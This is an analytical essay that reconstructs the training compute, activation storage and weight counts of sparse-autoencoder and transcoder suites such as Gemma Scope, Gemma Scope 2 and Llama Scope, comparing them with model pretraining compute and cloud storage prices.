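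The current release also leaves out some training runs. Lieberum and colleagues give a single learning rate (the size of each training step) of 7 × 10^-5 for all runs. But *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*, a change proposed by Aric, removed dictionaries with other learning rates from the 9B repository, so Google had trained and at first released some of those too. The paper also mentions sweeps over several layers and sites to choose the bandwidth, a training constant that affects how the latents' thresholds are learned. Neither the paper nor the announcement states whether the published compute includes runs like these, or runs that crashed.

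If the published total includes the tuning runs, the gap limits how large they can have been. If the 2,000 released runs were also spread evenly, everything else used at most about a fifth of the compute. If the total covers only the released dictionaries, the tuning could have used any amount.

The choice of counting rule matters more than the gap. At 10dW per token, which omits the gradient at the encoder's input, the dictionaries would need an average of 6.2 to 6.6 settings to reach the published range, which is possible but more than most of the folders above contain. At 2dW, the count for software that skips inactive latents, they would need more than 30, which the release rules out. The published percentages must therefore come from a dense count, most likely 12dW.

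### Where the compute went

Training compute is very unevenly distributed across the suite. The six dictionaries with a million latents are 1.3% of the suite but take about 30% of the training compute. The 233 dictionaries with 16,384 latents are just over half of the suite and take less than 5%.

A dictionary's training compute is proportional to its width times the number of tokens it trains on. A million-latent dictionary is 64 times as wide as the narrowest size and trains on four times as many tokens, so one run takes 256 times as much compute at the same site. On the 9B model, that run takes 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about twice as much as training all 126 of the narrowest dictionaries at one sparsity setting.

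Covering the model at low resolution therefore takes little compute. Training the 126 narrow dictionaries takes 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.08% of the 9B model's pretraining compute. Running the model on 4 billion tokens to produce their activations brings the total to 0.10%. With five sparsity settings, the total is still under 0.5%.

At 131,072 latents, the same coverage takes 16 times as much compute, because the dictionaries are eight times as wide and train on twice as many tokens. One sparsity setting takes 1.3% of pretraining compute and five take 6.7%. This entry in the table accounts for half of the suite's compute. Most of the published percentage comes from the dictionary widths and the number of settings, and much less comes from covering every layer and site.

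The regular grid takes 63% of the training compute, and the 49 additional dictionaries take the other 37%. About four-fifths of that 37% goes to the million-latent dictionaries, which cover only three layers of each model at one site. Omitting these six dictionaries and using five settings for everything else would cut the training compute from 6.0 × 10^22 to 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP without reducing layer coverage.

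### The share for each model

The announcement divides the compute for the whole suite by the pretraining compute of one model, although the suite covers two models fully and a third in part. Splitting the reconstructed total by model gives a ratio for each. The figures below assume five sparsity settings and leave out the forward passes, which make little difference to the ratios for the two smaller models.

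| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Dictionary training FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.61 billion | 2 trillion | 3.14 × 10^22 | 1.44 × 10^22 | 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.24 billion | 8 trillion | 4.44 × 10^23 | 4.40 × 10^22 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.2 billion | 13 trillion | 2.12 × 10^24 | 8.7 × 10^20 | 0.04% |

Counting the six dictionaries for the instruction-tuned model would raise the 9B ratio to 10.1%. If the unexplained part of the published compute were divided in the same proportions as the rest, the ratios would rise to about 11% for the 9B model and 51% for the 2B.

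Training dictionaries for the 2B model thus took nearly half as much compute as pretraining the model. The 9B dictionaries took about three times as much compute as the 2B dictionaries, but pretraining the 9B model took 14 times as much as pretraining the 2B model, because the 9B model has 3.5 times the parameters and saw four times as many tokens.

The million-latent dictionaries take especially large amounts of compute relative to the smaller model's pretraining. One run uses 1.5% as much compute as pretraining the 2B model, and the 15 runs across three layers and five settings use 22%. The regular grid, with two widths at every layer and site, uses 20% for the 2B model and 7% for the 9B. The ratio for the 27B model is low because Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at only three of its 46 layers, at one site and one width.

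The name "2B" is too imprecise for this calculation. Using exactly 2 billion parameters gives a pretraining compute of 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP and a ratio of 60%, which is 14 percentage points too high. For the 9B model, rounding the parameter count to 9 billion changes the ratio by less than half a percentage point.

### Changing the denominator

The announcement excludes the compute used to produce the distillation labels, which is large. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the actual next token in a text. The 2B and 9B models instead learned to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gave to the possible next tokens. Ji identifies the teacher as Gemma 2 27B. In the June 2024 version of *Gemma 2*, the Gemma Team says it ran the teacher over the text once and stored a sample of the probabilities.

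Running the teacher takes only a forward pass, but the teacher is almost three times the size of the 9B model. Labelling 8 trillion tokens takes

2 × (27.2 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 4.36 × 10^23 FLOP

This nearly equals the 4.44 × 10^23 FLOP for training the 9B model. In general, generating the labels takes as much compute as training the student when the teacher has three times as many parameters as the student, because the student uses 6 FLOP per parameter and the teacher uses 2.

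Counting the compute used for labelling doubles the denominator, so the published 15% becomes 7.6%. The 9B model's own ratio falls from 9.9% to 5.0%. The effect on the 2B model is larger because the same teacher is more than ten times its size. Labelling the 2B model's 2 trillion tokens takes 3.5 times as much compute as training it, so its ratio falls from 46% to 10%. If both models trained on some of the same text, the Gemma Team could have used the stored labels for both, and the 2B model's share of the labelling compute would be smaller.

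Either denominator is defensible. Excluding the labels makes the figure comparable with models that learned from text alone, such as GPT-3, and matches the usual definition of pretraining compute. Including them better shows how much the dictionaries added to the compute Google spent to produce the 9B model. Adding the teacher's own pretraining, which would reduce the 15% to about 2%, would be harder to justify, because the 27B model is a product in its own right and Google would have had to train it even without the smaller ones.

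The published 15% includes dictionary training for several models. Of that training, 73% was for the 9B base model, about a quarter was for the 2B model, and nearly 3% was for the 27B and the instruction-tuned 9B. The dictionaries for the 9B base model therefore took 10% to 11% of its pretraining compute, and using 15% would overestimate the compute for a similar suite on that model by between a third and a half. Dividing the published compute by the pretraining compute of the 2B and 9B models together gives 14%, but this average is far from the 2B model's own ratio.

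## Counting storage for activations and dictionary weights

Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope from about 20 PiB of saved activations. The dictionary weights take up thousands of times less space, but the developers have to keep them, whereas they can delete the activations when training ends.

### The activation store

The size of an activation store depends on three quantities:

store in bytes = tokens × bytes per number × (vector length, summed over every layer and site)

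For one residual-stream site of Gemma 2 9B, the vector has 3,584 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues stored each number at 32-bit precision, which takes 4 bytes, so 8 billion tokens need

(8 × 10^9) × 4 × 3,584 ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

This is 115 TB, or 104 TiB (a tebibyte, TiB, is 2^40 bytes), which they round to "about 100TiB".

The formula doesn't include dictionary width or sparsity setting, because ten dictionaries at the same site can read the same activation file. Adding widths and settings therefore increases compute but not the size of the activation store. Adding a site or a layer increases both.

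The formula also reproduces an older figure. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* puts the training data for early work on a small transformer at 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, or 100 TB. The activations from one Gemma 2 9B site take up about the same space. Anthropic used over twelve times as many tokens, but each vector was about a fourteenth the size.

### Rebuilding the 20 PiB

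Across all 42 layers of the 9B model, the three sites produce 42 × (4,096 + 3,584 + 3,584) = 473,088 numbers per token. Storing them at 4 bytes each takes 1.9 megabytes per token. The table applies the same calculation to the rest of the suite, using the vector lengths in *Gemma 2* and the token budgets in the Gemma Scope paper.

| Activations | Numbers per token | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
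| 9B, all layers, three sites | 473,088 | 8 billion | 13.4 PiB |
| 2B, all layers, three sites | 173,056 | 8 billion | 4.9 PiB |
| 2B, MLP inputs for the transcoders | 59,904 | 4 billion | 0.9 PiB |
| 2B and 9B, further tokens for the million-latent dictionaries | 17,664 | 8 billion | 0.5 PiB |
| 27B, three layers | 13,824 | 8 billion | 0.4 PiB |
| 9B instruction-tuned, three layers | 10,752 | 8 billion | 0.3 PiB |
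| Total | | | 20.4 PiB |

The first two rows total 18.4 PiB, but Lieberum and colleagues give about 17 PiB for them. Rounding probably explains most of the difference, because their figures of 100 TiB for each 9B site and 67 TiB for each 2B site add up to 17.4 PiB.

They also stored a "generous buffer of additional tokens" but don't give its size. The table doesn't include this buffer, so the actual total was probably somewhat above 20 PiB.

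### How many forward passes a store saves

One forward pass over T tokens takes 2NT FLOP, and pretraining on D tokens takes 6ND, so

compute for one pass ÷ pretraining compute = T/(3D)

Model size cancels out. For the 9B model, T is 8 billion and D is 8 trillion, so one pass takes 1/3,000 of pretraining compute, or about 0.03%.

The passes use a lot of compute only when there are many of them. Training the 131,072-latent dictionaries at 126 positions with five sparsity settings takes 630 runs. A separate pass for each run would use 630/3,000, or 21%, of pretraining compute, about three times as much as training the dictionaries themselves. Stopping each pass at the last layer it needs and skipping the final prediction step would reduce this to about 10%.

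A developer could also choose an option between 1 pass and 630, such as running the model once for each sparsity setting and training the dictionaries for all 126 positions at once. This takes five passes, or 0.17% of pretraining compute. The obstacle is fitting all 126 dictionaries in accelerator memory during training.

Lieberum and colleagues, who estimate that 10 to 100 days of storage typically costs at least ten times less than one regeneration, name three situations that favour regeneration instead:

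- The developer has a hard limit on disk space.
- The disks are too slow to keep the chips busy.
- The developer knows the exact combinations of training settings in advance.

In the last case, one pass can supply every run at once, so storing the activations saves no computation. For the 630 dictionaries above, this would require holding about 620 billion weights in accelerator memory. Ordinary 32-bit training needs 16 bytes per weight, or 9.9 TB in total, which would fill the entire memory of 124 H100s with 80 GB each. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to vary the sparsity independently of other settings and to retrain dictionaries at any time, so they could not have fixed everything beforehand.

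### Pricing the choice

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* listed standard storage in one region at $0.000027397 per GiB per hour in June 2026. This is about $0.02 per GiB per month, or $0.67 per TiB per day. Storing one site of the 9B model therefore costs $70 a day, and storing 20 PiB costs about $13,800.

One forward pass of the 9B model over 8 billion tokens takes 1.48 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 83 hours on one H100 at 50% utilisation. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the pass costs about $250.

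At these prices, the claim about 10 to 100 days does not hold for this model. Storing one site for 10 days costs $700, nearly three times as much as regenerating it, and storing it for 100 days costs 28 times as much as regenerating it. An H100 would have to cost about $85 an hour for 10 days of storage to cost a tenth as much as one pass.

Google's costs may have been very different. Lieberum and colleagues say that the exact numbers depend on the model and infrastructure, and they had no reason to use the public price of disk space. Their chips may also have been slower. The same pass takes about 670 hours on a TPUv3 chip at 50% utilisation, and longer if the language model runs at 32-bit precision. But even at ten times the cost, or $2,500, regeneration would be only 3.6 times the price of storing one site for 10 days. The claim may be true inside Google, but a developer who rents both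 disks and chips shouldn't rely on it.

Storage compares even less favourably when one pass supplies many sites. The table below gives the resources needed for the 630 dictionaries, excluding training compute.

| Method | Passes | H100-hours | Compute at $3 an hour | Disk for 10 days | Disk for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dictionaries trained together | 1 | 83 | $250 | none | none |
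| One pass per sparsity setting | 5 | 415 | $1,200 | none | none |
| One pass per position | 126 | 10,500 | $31,000 | none | none |
| One pass per dictionary | 630 | 52,300 | $157,000 | none | none |
| One pass, all activations stored | 1 | 83 | $250 | $93,000 | $930,000 |

Storing activations from all 126 positions costs about $9,300 a day, as much as 37 forward passes. Storage is cheaper than running a separate pass for each dictionary if the developer deletes the activations within about 17 days. It is never cheaper than training the dictionaries in a few large groups, if the developer has enough accelerator memory for that.

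Storing activations from a single site can be more cost-effective. Suppose a developer trains ten dictionaries at one site, using two widths and five settings, and the narrow ones need only half the tokens. Training them separately takes the equivalent of 7.5 full passes, while storing the site's activations reduces this to one. The 6.5 passes avoided save $1,600, enough to pay for 23 days of disk space. A single run at the wider size took about a day on eight TPUv3 chips, so the developer can train all ten dictionaries and delete the files within that time.

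Llama Scope had less to gain than Gemma Scope from saving activations to disk, because each site has only two dictionaries. It kept a buffer of activations in memory, trained on vectors drawn from it at random, and ran the language model again to refill the buffer whenever half of it was used up. A single A100 was enough to train a dictionary on the 8B model this way. Llama Scope estimates that saving the activations in advance would have required about 2 TB of disk. At 8,192 bytes per token, that holds about 240 million tokens for one site, which is much smaller than a store on Gemma Scope's scale. Eight billion tokens would need 66 TB per site.

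Disk and compute prices have both been rising. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in September that hard drives and solid-state drives had doubled in price. *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reported in November that prices for NetApp's hard-drive systems had risen by up to 40%. *Grand prix* (Sayer, 2026) reported that the European cloud company OVHcloud had raised its server and cloud prices by up to 87%. None of these changes is large enough to reverse the result. Even if the price of an H100-hour doubled to $6 and disk prices stayed the same, 10 days of storage for one site would still cost more than one pass.

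Storing activations also saves time, which these prices don't include. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training dictionaries, compared stored activations with activations generated during training. Reading them from disk was the fastest way to supply the training run. Writing the files took extra time at the start, but several machines could share that work, and storage saved time overall once training had reused the activations enough times.

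### Reading and shuffling

A training run can use activations only as fast as the disks deliver them. In Gemma Scope's reported example, a 59-megabyte batch takes 45 milliseconds to process, so the chips need 1.2 GiB/s. This is consistent with the paper's figure of more than 1 GiB/s for one dictionary. If the disks delivered only 0.5 GiB/s, the run would take 2.4 times as long and use about 470 chip-hours instead of 195 for the same FLOP count.

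Training five sparsity settings at once would require about 6 GiB/s if each run read the disk separately. Lieberum and colleagues instead set up servers that read each batch once and passed it to every run at that site. This avoids paying for faster disks such as Google Cloud's Rapid storage, which costs 5.5 times as much as the standard kind, or about $390 a day for one site.

Cheaper storage doesn't solve the problem either. Google Cloud's Nearline storage costs half as much as standard storage, but each read costs $0.01 per GiB. Reading the activations from one site of the 9B model once would cost about $1,070, more than four times the price of regenerating them.

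Shuffling can also add to the data read and written. Neighbouring activations come from the same text, so developers mix them up before training. In Anthropic's early method, every job read the entire dataset to pick out its own share, which eventually took days. The team replaced this with rounds of shuffling in which each job reads only part of the data, shuffles it and divides it among many smaller files. Each round makes the remaining shuffles about 100 times smaller but reads and rewrites the whole store.

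Lieberum and colleagues avoided those rewrites by shuffling in groups of about a million activations. For the 9B model, a million residual-stream activations take up 13 GiB, which fits in one machine's memory and is within the 10 to 20 GiB range of their file sizes. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but didn't test this systematically.

### Smaller numbers and compression

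Storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the storage needed. Gemma Scope's 20.4 PiB would shrink to 10.2 PiB, and storing the activations from one site of the 9B model would cost $35 a day. He and colleagues used a 16-bit format, bfloat16, for all their activations and calculations.

Llama Scope justifies storing activations at 16 bits by citing Gemma Scope, which found a negligible difference between 16-bit and 32-bit precision. But Gemma Scope tested this only when using finished dictionaries, which had been trained at 32 bits. Llama Scope's own results are better evidence for 16-bit storage, because its dictionaries trained successfully on 16-bit activations, though it had no 32-bit set for comparison.

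Draye and colleagues rounded activations to 8-bit integers and then compressed them with zstd, a general-purpose compression program. Together, these steps made the files up to 3.6 times smaller. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, which is a serious drawback because a dictionary is meant to reconstruct those activations closely.

Their example is a 300-million-token store for Llama-3.2-1B, which they say shrank from about 20 TB to about 4 TB, a factor of five rather than 3.6. The starting size is also hard to reproduce. The model has 16 layers and a width of 2,048, and their dictionaries need both the input and the output of each MLP. At 16 bits per number, the formula gives 39 TB, about twice the published figure. Storing only one of the two vectors, or using 8 bits for both, would give 20 TB. The example supports a large saving, but its exact size is uncertain.

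Keeping activations for fewer tokens can save more than any of this. After training, researchers still need some activations to find text examples that activate each latent. Anthropic used 100 million tokens for this and kept their activations on disk to avoid recomputing them. For all 126 positions of Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 100 million tokens take up 172 TiB at 32-bit precision, which is 1/80 of the full 9B store and costs about $116 a day.

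### Counting the dictionary weights

Llama Scope has 128 dictionaries of each width, all with a vector length of 4,096. At 2dW weights per dictionary, the total is

2 × 4,096 × 128 × (32,768 + 131,072) ≈ 1.72 × 10^11

The suite therefore has about 172 billion weights, or 21 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it covers. At 16 bits per weight, they take up 344 GB, compared with 16 GB for the model. The wider dictionaries account for four-fifths of the total.

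Gemma Scope's 457 configurations contain 224 billion weights. With five sparsity settings for each configuration, the total is 1.12 trillion weights, which take up 4.5 TB at 32-bit precision. Storing these weights on Google Cloud's standard storage costs about $83 a month, compared with about $420,000 a month for the 20 PiB of activations. The activations take up about 5,000 times as much space as the weights. The same pattern holds for Gemma Scope 2, for which Google DeepMind reported 110 PB of stored data.

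The 2dW formula doesn't apply to dictionaries that span several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer but writes to that layer and every later one. With L layers and w latents per layer, the count is

weights = d × w × (L + L(L + 1)/2)

The L in the brackets counts the encoders, and the other term counts the decoders. The decoder term is why McDougall and colleagues found that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. The cross-layer transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained on Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, so it has about 20 billion weights. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same number of latents, would have 4.3 billion in total.

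### Memory needed only during training

Training a dictionary takes much more memory than storing it. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, which together are called the optimizer state. At 32-bit precision, each weight takes 4 bytes in the finished dictionary but 16 during training: 4 for the weight itself, 4 for its current gradient and 8 for the two averages.

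A 131,072-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 9B takes 15 GB during training and 3.8 GB afterwards. With a million latents, it takes 120 GB during training, more than one H100 can hold.

Storing the averages at lower precision reduces this memory but may reduce quality. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post by chanind-goodfire on the website of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a million-latent dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary has 4.83 billion weights, and the two averages take up 36 GiB at 32 bits and 9.1 GiB at 8 bits. At full precision, training didn't fit on one H100. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages, memory use peaked at about 46 GiB, although this also required recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

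To measure the effect on quality, chanind-goodfire trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents. Using 8-bit averages made no detectable difference on 113 classification tasks. The training data left out the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large. On these tokens, the reconstruction error with 8-bit averages was 23 times that of a full-precision dictionary. Stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random so that small changes are preserved on average, reduced this to about twice the full-precision error and took only slightly longer.

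In dictionaries with learned thresholds, the type used in Gemma Scope, the number of active latents per token rose from 17 to 70 with 8-bit averages and otherwise identical training settings. In one shorter run, keeping full-precision averages for only the thresholds largely fixed this. Without that fix, a developer who uses 8-bit averages to save memory could end up with dictionaries at the wrong sparsity.

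The optimizer state also takes up disk space during training. To resume a run after a crash, a developer has to save the averages along with the weights, which takes 12 bytes per weight at 32-bit precision. Saving one checkpoint for every dictionary in a suite the size of Llama Scope would take 2.1 TB. Deleting the averages after training leaves 687 GB, and converting the weights to 16 bits reduces that to 344 GB.

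## Estimating suites that publish no compute figure

Google published a compute figure for Gemma Scope, about 15% of one model's pretraining compute. For a suite without one, a reader can make an estimate in four steps:

1. Read the configuration: the layers, sites, widths and sparsity settings, and the length of the vector at each site.
2. Look for the token budget in the paper, the training code and the model cards. If it isn't there, infer it from the amount of stored data, or leave it open and give the compute per billion tokens.
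3. Multiply 12dW by the token budget for each dictionary, add up the results, and add the language model's forward passes.
4. Give a range, because an unknown token budget or an efficient kernel can change the total several times over.

If every dictionary in a suite has the same token budget, the third step reduces to 6 × total weights × tokens.

### Llama Scope

Llama Scope's 128 dictionaries of each width all read vectors of 4,096 numbers, so one token takes

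12 × 4,096 × 128 × (32,768 + 131,072) ≈ 1.03 × 10^12 FLOP

Training the dictionaries takes about 10^21 FLOP per billion tokens. Meta pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8.03 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Each billion tokens of dictionary training therefore takes about 0.14% as much compute as pretraining the model.

He and colleagues do not report the total number of tokens they trained on. They say that they used SlimPajama, a public text collection, and cut each document to 1,024 tokens. Their 2 TB storage estimate is weak evidence for the total because it describes a store they chose not to build.

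The training code is more helpful. OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs*, the code repository of the team behind Llama Scope, includes a script for replicating the suite that sets 800 million tokens for the narrow dictionaries and 1.6 billion for the wide ones. The script's learning rate and its 50 active latents match the paper for both widths. However, OpenMOSS warns that the repository's examples are outdated, and this script calls a training program that is missing from the examples folder. The budgets are plausible for this team, which also uses 800 million tokens in the example training run for its newer library, *Llamascopium*.

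With the script's budgets, training the 256 dictionaries takes 1.48 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.21% of pretraining compute. The wide dictionaries account for 89% of the dictionary training compute.

This leaves out the compute used to run the language model. He et al. generated activations during training, and their script trains one dictionary per launch, for a given layer, site and width. If they ran it 256 times, Llama-3.1-8B processed 307 billion tokens in total. That takes 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP if every forward pass goes through the whole model, and 2.2 × 10^21 if each pass stops at the layer it needs. Both figures are higher than the compute for training the dictionaries, which fits their remark that generating activations was slower than the training steps.

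| Assumption for Llama Scope | FLOP | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse kernels, one shared forward pass | 2.7 × 10^20 | 0.04% |
| Dense kernels, dictionaries only | 1.5 × 10^21 | 0.21% |
| Dense kernels, one run per dictionary, stopping early | 3.7 × 10^21 | 0.5% |
| Dense kernels, one full run per dictionary | 6.4 × 10^21 | 0.9% |

The last two rows are the most realistic. The second row is better for comparison with other suites because it counts the same thing as the estimates for Gemma Scope's dictionaries.

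On that basis, training Gemma Scope's regular grid of two widths at every layer and site took about 7% as much compute as pretraining Gemma 2 9B, 35 times Llama Scope's share. A factor of five comes from Gemma Scope having about five sparsity settings to Llama Scope's one. Another factor of 4.3 comes mostly from Gemma Scope's token budgets, which were five times as large. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from pretraining, because Llama-3.1-8B is slightly smaller than Gemma 2 9B but was trained on almost twice as many tokens. With Gemma Scope's token budgets and five sparsity settings, Llama Scope's dictionaries would have taken 5.1% as much compute as pretraining Llama-3.1-8B.

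He and colleagues also appear to have trained more dictionaries than they released. They compare their TopK dictionaries with an older design at every layer, site and width, which suggests a second set of 256. If that set had the same token budgets, the total doubles.

On the model card, He and colleagues advise against using the wide attention-output dictionaries because many of their latents are inactive. These 32 dictionaries took 22% of the suite's dictionary training compute.

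### Inferring Gemma Scope 2's token budget from its storage

McDougall and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 with two totals, about 110 PB of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. Neither the announcement nor the technical paper gives a token budget or a compute figure. The storage total is the more useful of the two, because turning the storage formula round gives the number of tokens:

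tokens = stored bytes ÷ (bytes per number × numbers per token)

The first Gemma Scope provides a test because its token budgets are public. Its two fully covered models produce 706,048 numbers per token, including the inputs to the transcoders. At 4 bytes per number, 20 PiB holds the activations for 8.0 billion tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues trained most widths on 8 billion. The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation ignores the spare tokens they stored and treats the transcoder inputs as if they covered 8 billion tokens instead of 4 billion.

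At each layer of the five Gemma 3 models, the developers need the attention output, which has length a, and the MLP input, MLP output and residual stream, which each have length d. That makes a + 3d numbers per layer.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Model width (d) | Attention output (a) | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 640 | 1,024 | 52,992 |
| 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 1,024 | 116,480 |
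| 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 2,048 | 330,752 |
| 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 4,096 | 749,568 |
| 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 4,096 | 1,253,888 |
| Total | 188 | | | 2,503,680 |

At 32-bit precision, saving one token's activations from all five models takes 10.0 MB, so 110 PB holds activations for 11.0 billion tokens. If "petabytes" in the announcement meant pebibytes, the total is 12.4 billion tokens.

Two other assumptions matter more: which versions of the models the store covers, and how many bits each stored number takes. Each model also has an instruction-tuned version, which Google trained further to follow requests in a chat. If the developers stored equal amounts for both versions, the store holds 5.5 billion tokens for each. If they stored 16-bit numbers for the base models only, it holds 22 billion.

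Eight billion tokens is a reasonable choice within this range. McDougall and colleagues say they largely kept the first release's training methods and describe only the differences, and they mention no change to the token budget or precision. Storing the base models' activations for eight billion tokens at 32 bits would take 80 PB. The remaining 30 PB could hold the instruction-tuned models' activations and some spare tokens.

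### Compute for each Gemma 3 model

Every layer has two widths, 16,384 and 262,144 latents. For each width there are two autoencoders at each of the three sites and four transcoders. The training compute per token for one layer is therefore

12 × (16,384 + 262,144) × [2(a + 2d) + 4d]

For the 1B model, the expression in square brackets is 11,264. Multiplying by 26 layers and 8 billion tokens gives

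12 × 278,528 × 11,264 × 26 × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP

Google pretrained this model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The dictionaries take 65% as much compute. The table repeats the calculation for the other models. The parameter counts exclude the image encoder in the three largest models, and the pretraining figures exclude the teacher model that produced training labels.

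| Gemma 3 model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Dictionary training FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.27 billion | 6 trillion | 9.7 × 10^21 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 35% |
| 1B | 1.0 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.8 × 10^21 | 65% |
| 4B | 3.9 billion | 4 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^22 | 24% |
| 12B | 11.8 billion | 12 trillion | 8.5 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 5.9% |
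| 27B | 27.0 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 3.7% |
| Family | | | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 5.2% |

Google pretrained the 270M model on three times as many tokens as the 1B model, so its ratio is lower. The family's ratio is close to those of the two largest models because they account for 96% of the pretraining compute. A simple average of the five ratios would be 27%, which is not representative of the family or of a typical large model.

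The estimate of 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for Gemma Scope 2 is about 2.5 times Gemma Scope's published compute, although Gemma Scope 2 stored 4.9 times as much data. Storage grew faster than compute partly because Gemma Scope 2 used each stored vector to train fewer dictionaries, with two sparsity settings per autoencoder compared with about five in Gemma Scope.

Training the dictionaries on each billion tokens takes 0.65% as much compute as pretraining the family, so the total would be 3.6% at 5.5 billion tokens and 14% at 22 billion. Reducing the narrow dictionaries' budget to the 4 billion tokens used in Gemma Scope would lower the total only from 5.2% to 5.1%.

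Kernel choice is less of a problem than for Llama Scope. Every dictionary in the release uses JumpReLU, and McDougall and colleagues found no benefit in extending sparse kernels to JumpReLU autoencoders at their scale. The dense count is therefore right for the single-layer autoencoders.

Their account of the transcoders is less clear. They typically trained "multi-layer SAEs and transcoders" with BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch and works well with sparse kernels. They then converted the results to JumpReLU. The quoted phrase probably means multi-layer SAEs and multi-layer transcoders. If it also includes the single-layer transcoders, the part that makes up 41% of the estimated compute shrinks about sixfold, and the family's ratio drops to 3.4%.

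### What "over 1 trillion parameters" can mean

The parameter total is an unreliable basis for estimating compute, because "over 1 trillion" could refer to several different sets of dictionaries. With exactly 1 trillion weights and 8 billion tokens, the rule of six gives 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1.5% of pretraining compute, which is less than a third of the estimate above.

| Dictionaries counted | Number | Weights |
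|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders at every layer, one for each site and width | 1,128 | 1.03 trillion |
| The same, plus one transcoder for each layer and width | 1,504 | 1.39 trillion |
| All dictionaries in the all-layer set, base models | 3,760 | 3.51 trillion |
| The same, plus larger sweeps at four layers of each model | 4,720 | 4.40 trillion |
| The same, plus the instruction-tuned versions | 9,440 | 8.80 trillion |

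The first two rows are closest to the published wording and follow the first Gemma Scope's convention of counting each configuration once. But the last row's 8.8 trillion is also over 1 trillion, so it's unclear from the wording which count is right. At 32-bit precision, the first row takes up about 4 TB of disk space and the last about 35 TB.

The files themselves are a more reliable source for an exact count than the model cards. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the card for the instruction-tuned 4B model, lists a folder of cross-layer transcoders, although its introduction says only the 270M and 1B models have them. It also describes the 4B model's residual-stream folder as covering the 270M base model. The cards probably share a template. Each dictionary comes with a configuration file that gives its exact sparsity.

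### Work outside the estimate

The estimate covers the dictionaries that exist for every layer. McDougall and colleagues also trained a denser set at four layers of each model, with three sparsity settings and more widths, including residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents. These 960 dictionaries would add about 25% to the compute at 8 billion tokens, or 21% if the two sets share dictionaries wherever their settings overlap. Extra copies with different random seeds would add a little more.

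The sweeps matter most for the 1B model, which has only 26 layers. Including them raises the compute for training its dictionaries from 65% of its pretraining compute to between 90% and 95%. If the developers also kept Gemma Scope's token budgets, with 16 billion tokens for the million-latent dictionaries, the figure would be 100% to 105%.

McDougall and colleagues made each instruction-tuned version by fine-tuning the finished base dictionary on chat data. The user prompts came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models wrote the responses. Training from scratch on 8 billion tokens would have doubled the estimate, but fine-tuning needs fewer tokens because most latents carry over.

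The number of chat tokens used for fine-tuning is not reported. If it was a billion (a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each), fine-tuning the all-layer dictionaries would take another 0.65% of the model family's pretraining compute.

The storage total gives a better limit on compute. The two versions of a dictionary have the same shape, so training on a token takes the same compute in both, and only their combined token budget matters. If the 110 PB contains 32-bit activations for both versions, that combined budget is at most 11.0 billion tokens. If each dictionary was trained on each stored token at most once, the all-layer dictionaries for both versions took no more than 7.2% of pretraining compute. Adding the four-layer sweeps raises the limit to 9%. Storing the activations at 16 bits would double both limits.

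All five models have crosscoders, dictionaries that reconstruct the residual stream at several layers at once. These crosscoders cover the same four layers as the sweeps, and each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and the later ones. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders for the whole model.

The size of these dictionaries is uncertain because the published widths could refer to the whole dictionary or to each layer. For the base models, that means about 0.25 trillion weights if the widths cover the whole dictionary, or 2.5 trillion if they are per layer. If they are per layer, ordinary matrix kernels would add 70% to the estimated compute at 8 billion tokens, while the sparse kernels that McDougall and colleagues used for these models would add only about 3%.

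They also saved training time by building the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. Joining the dictionaries alone produced redundant latents, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. The developers therefore selected latents from the earliest layer upwards, and each time they selected one, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They then reduced the number of active latents to its target over 50,000 steps.

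At the stated training batch size of 4,096, those steps cover about 200 million tokens, a small part of an 8-billion-token budget. The paper doesn't say how long training continued afterwards, so the 3% could be too high.

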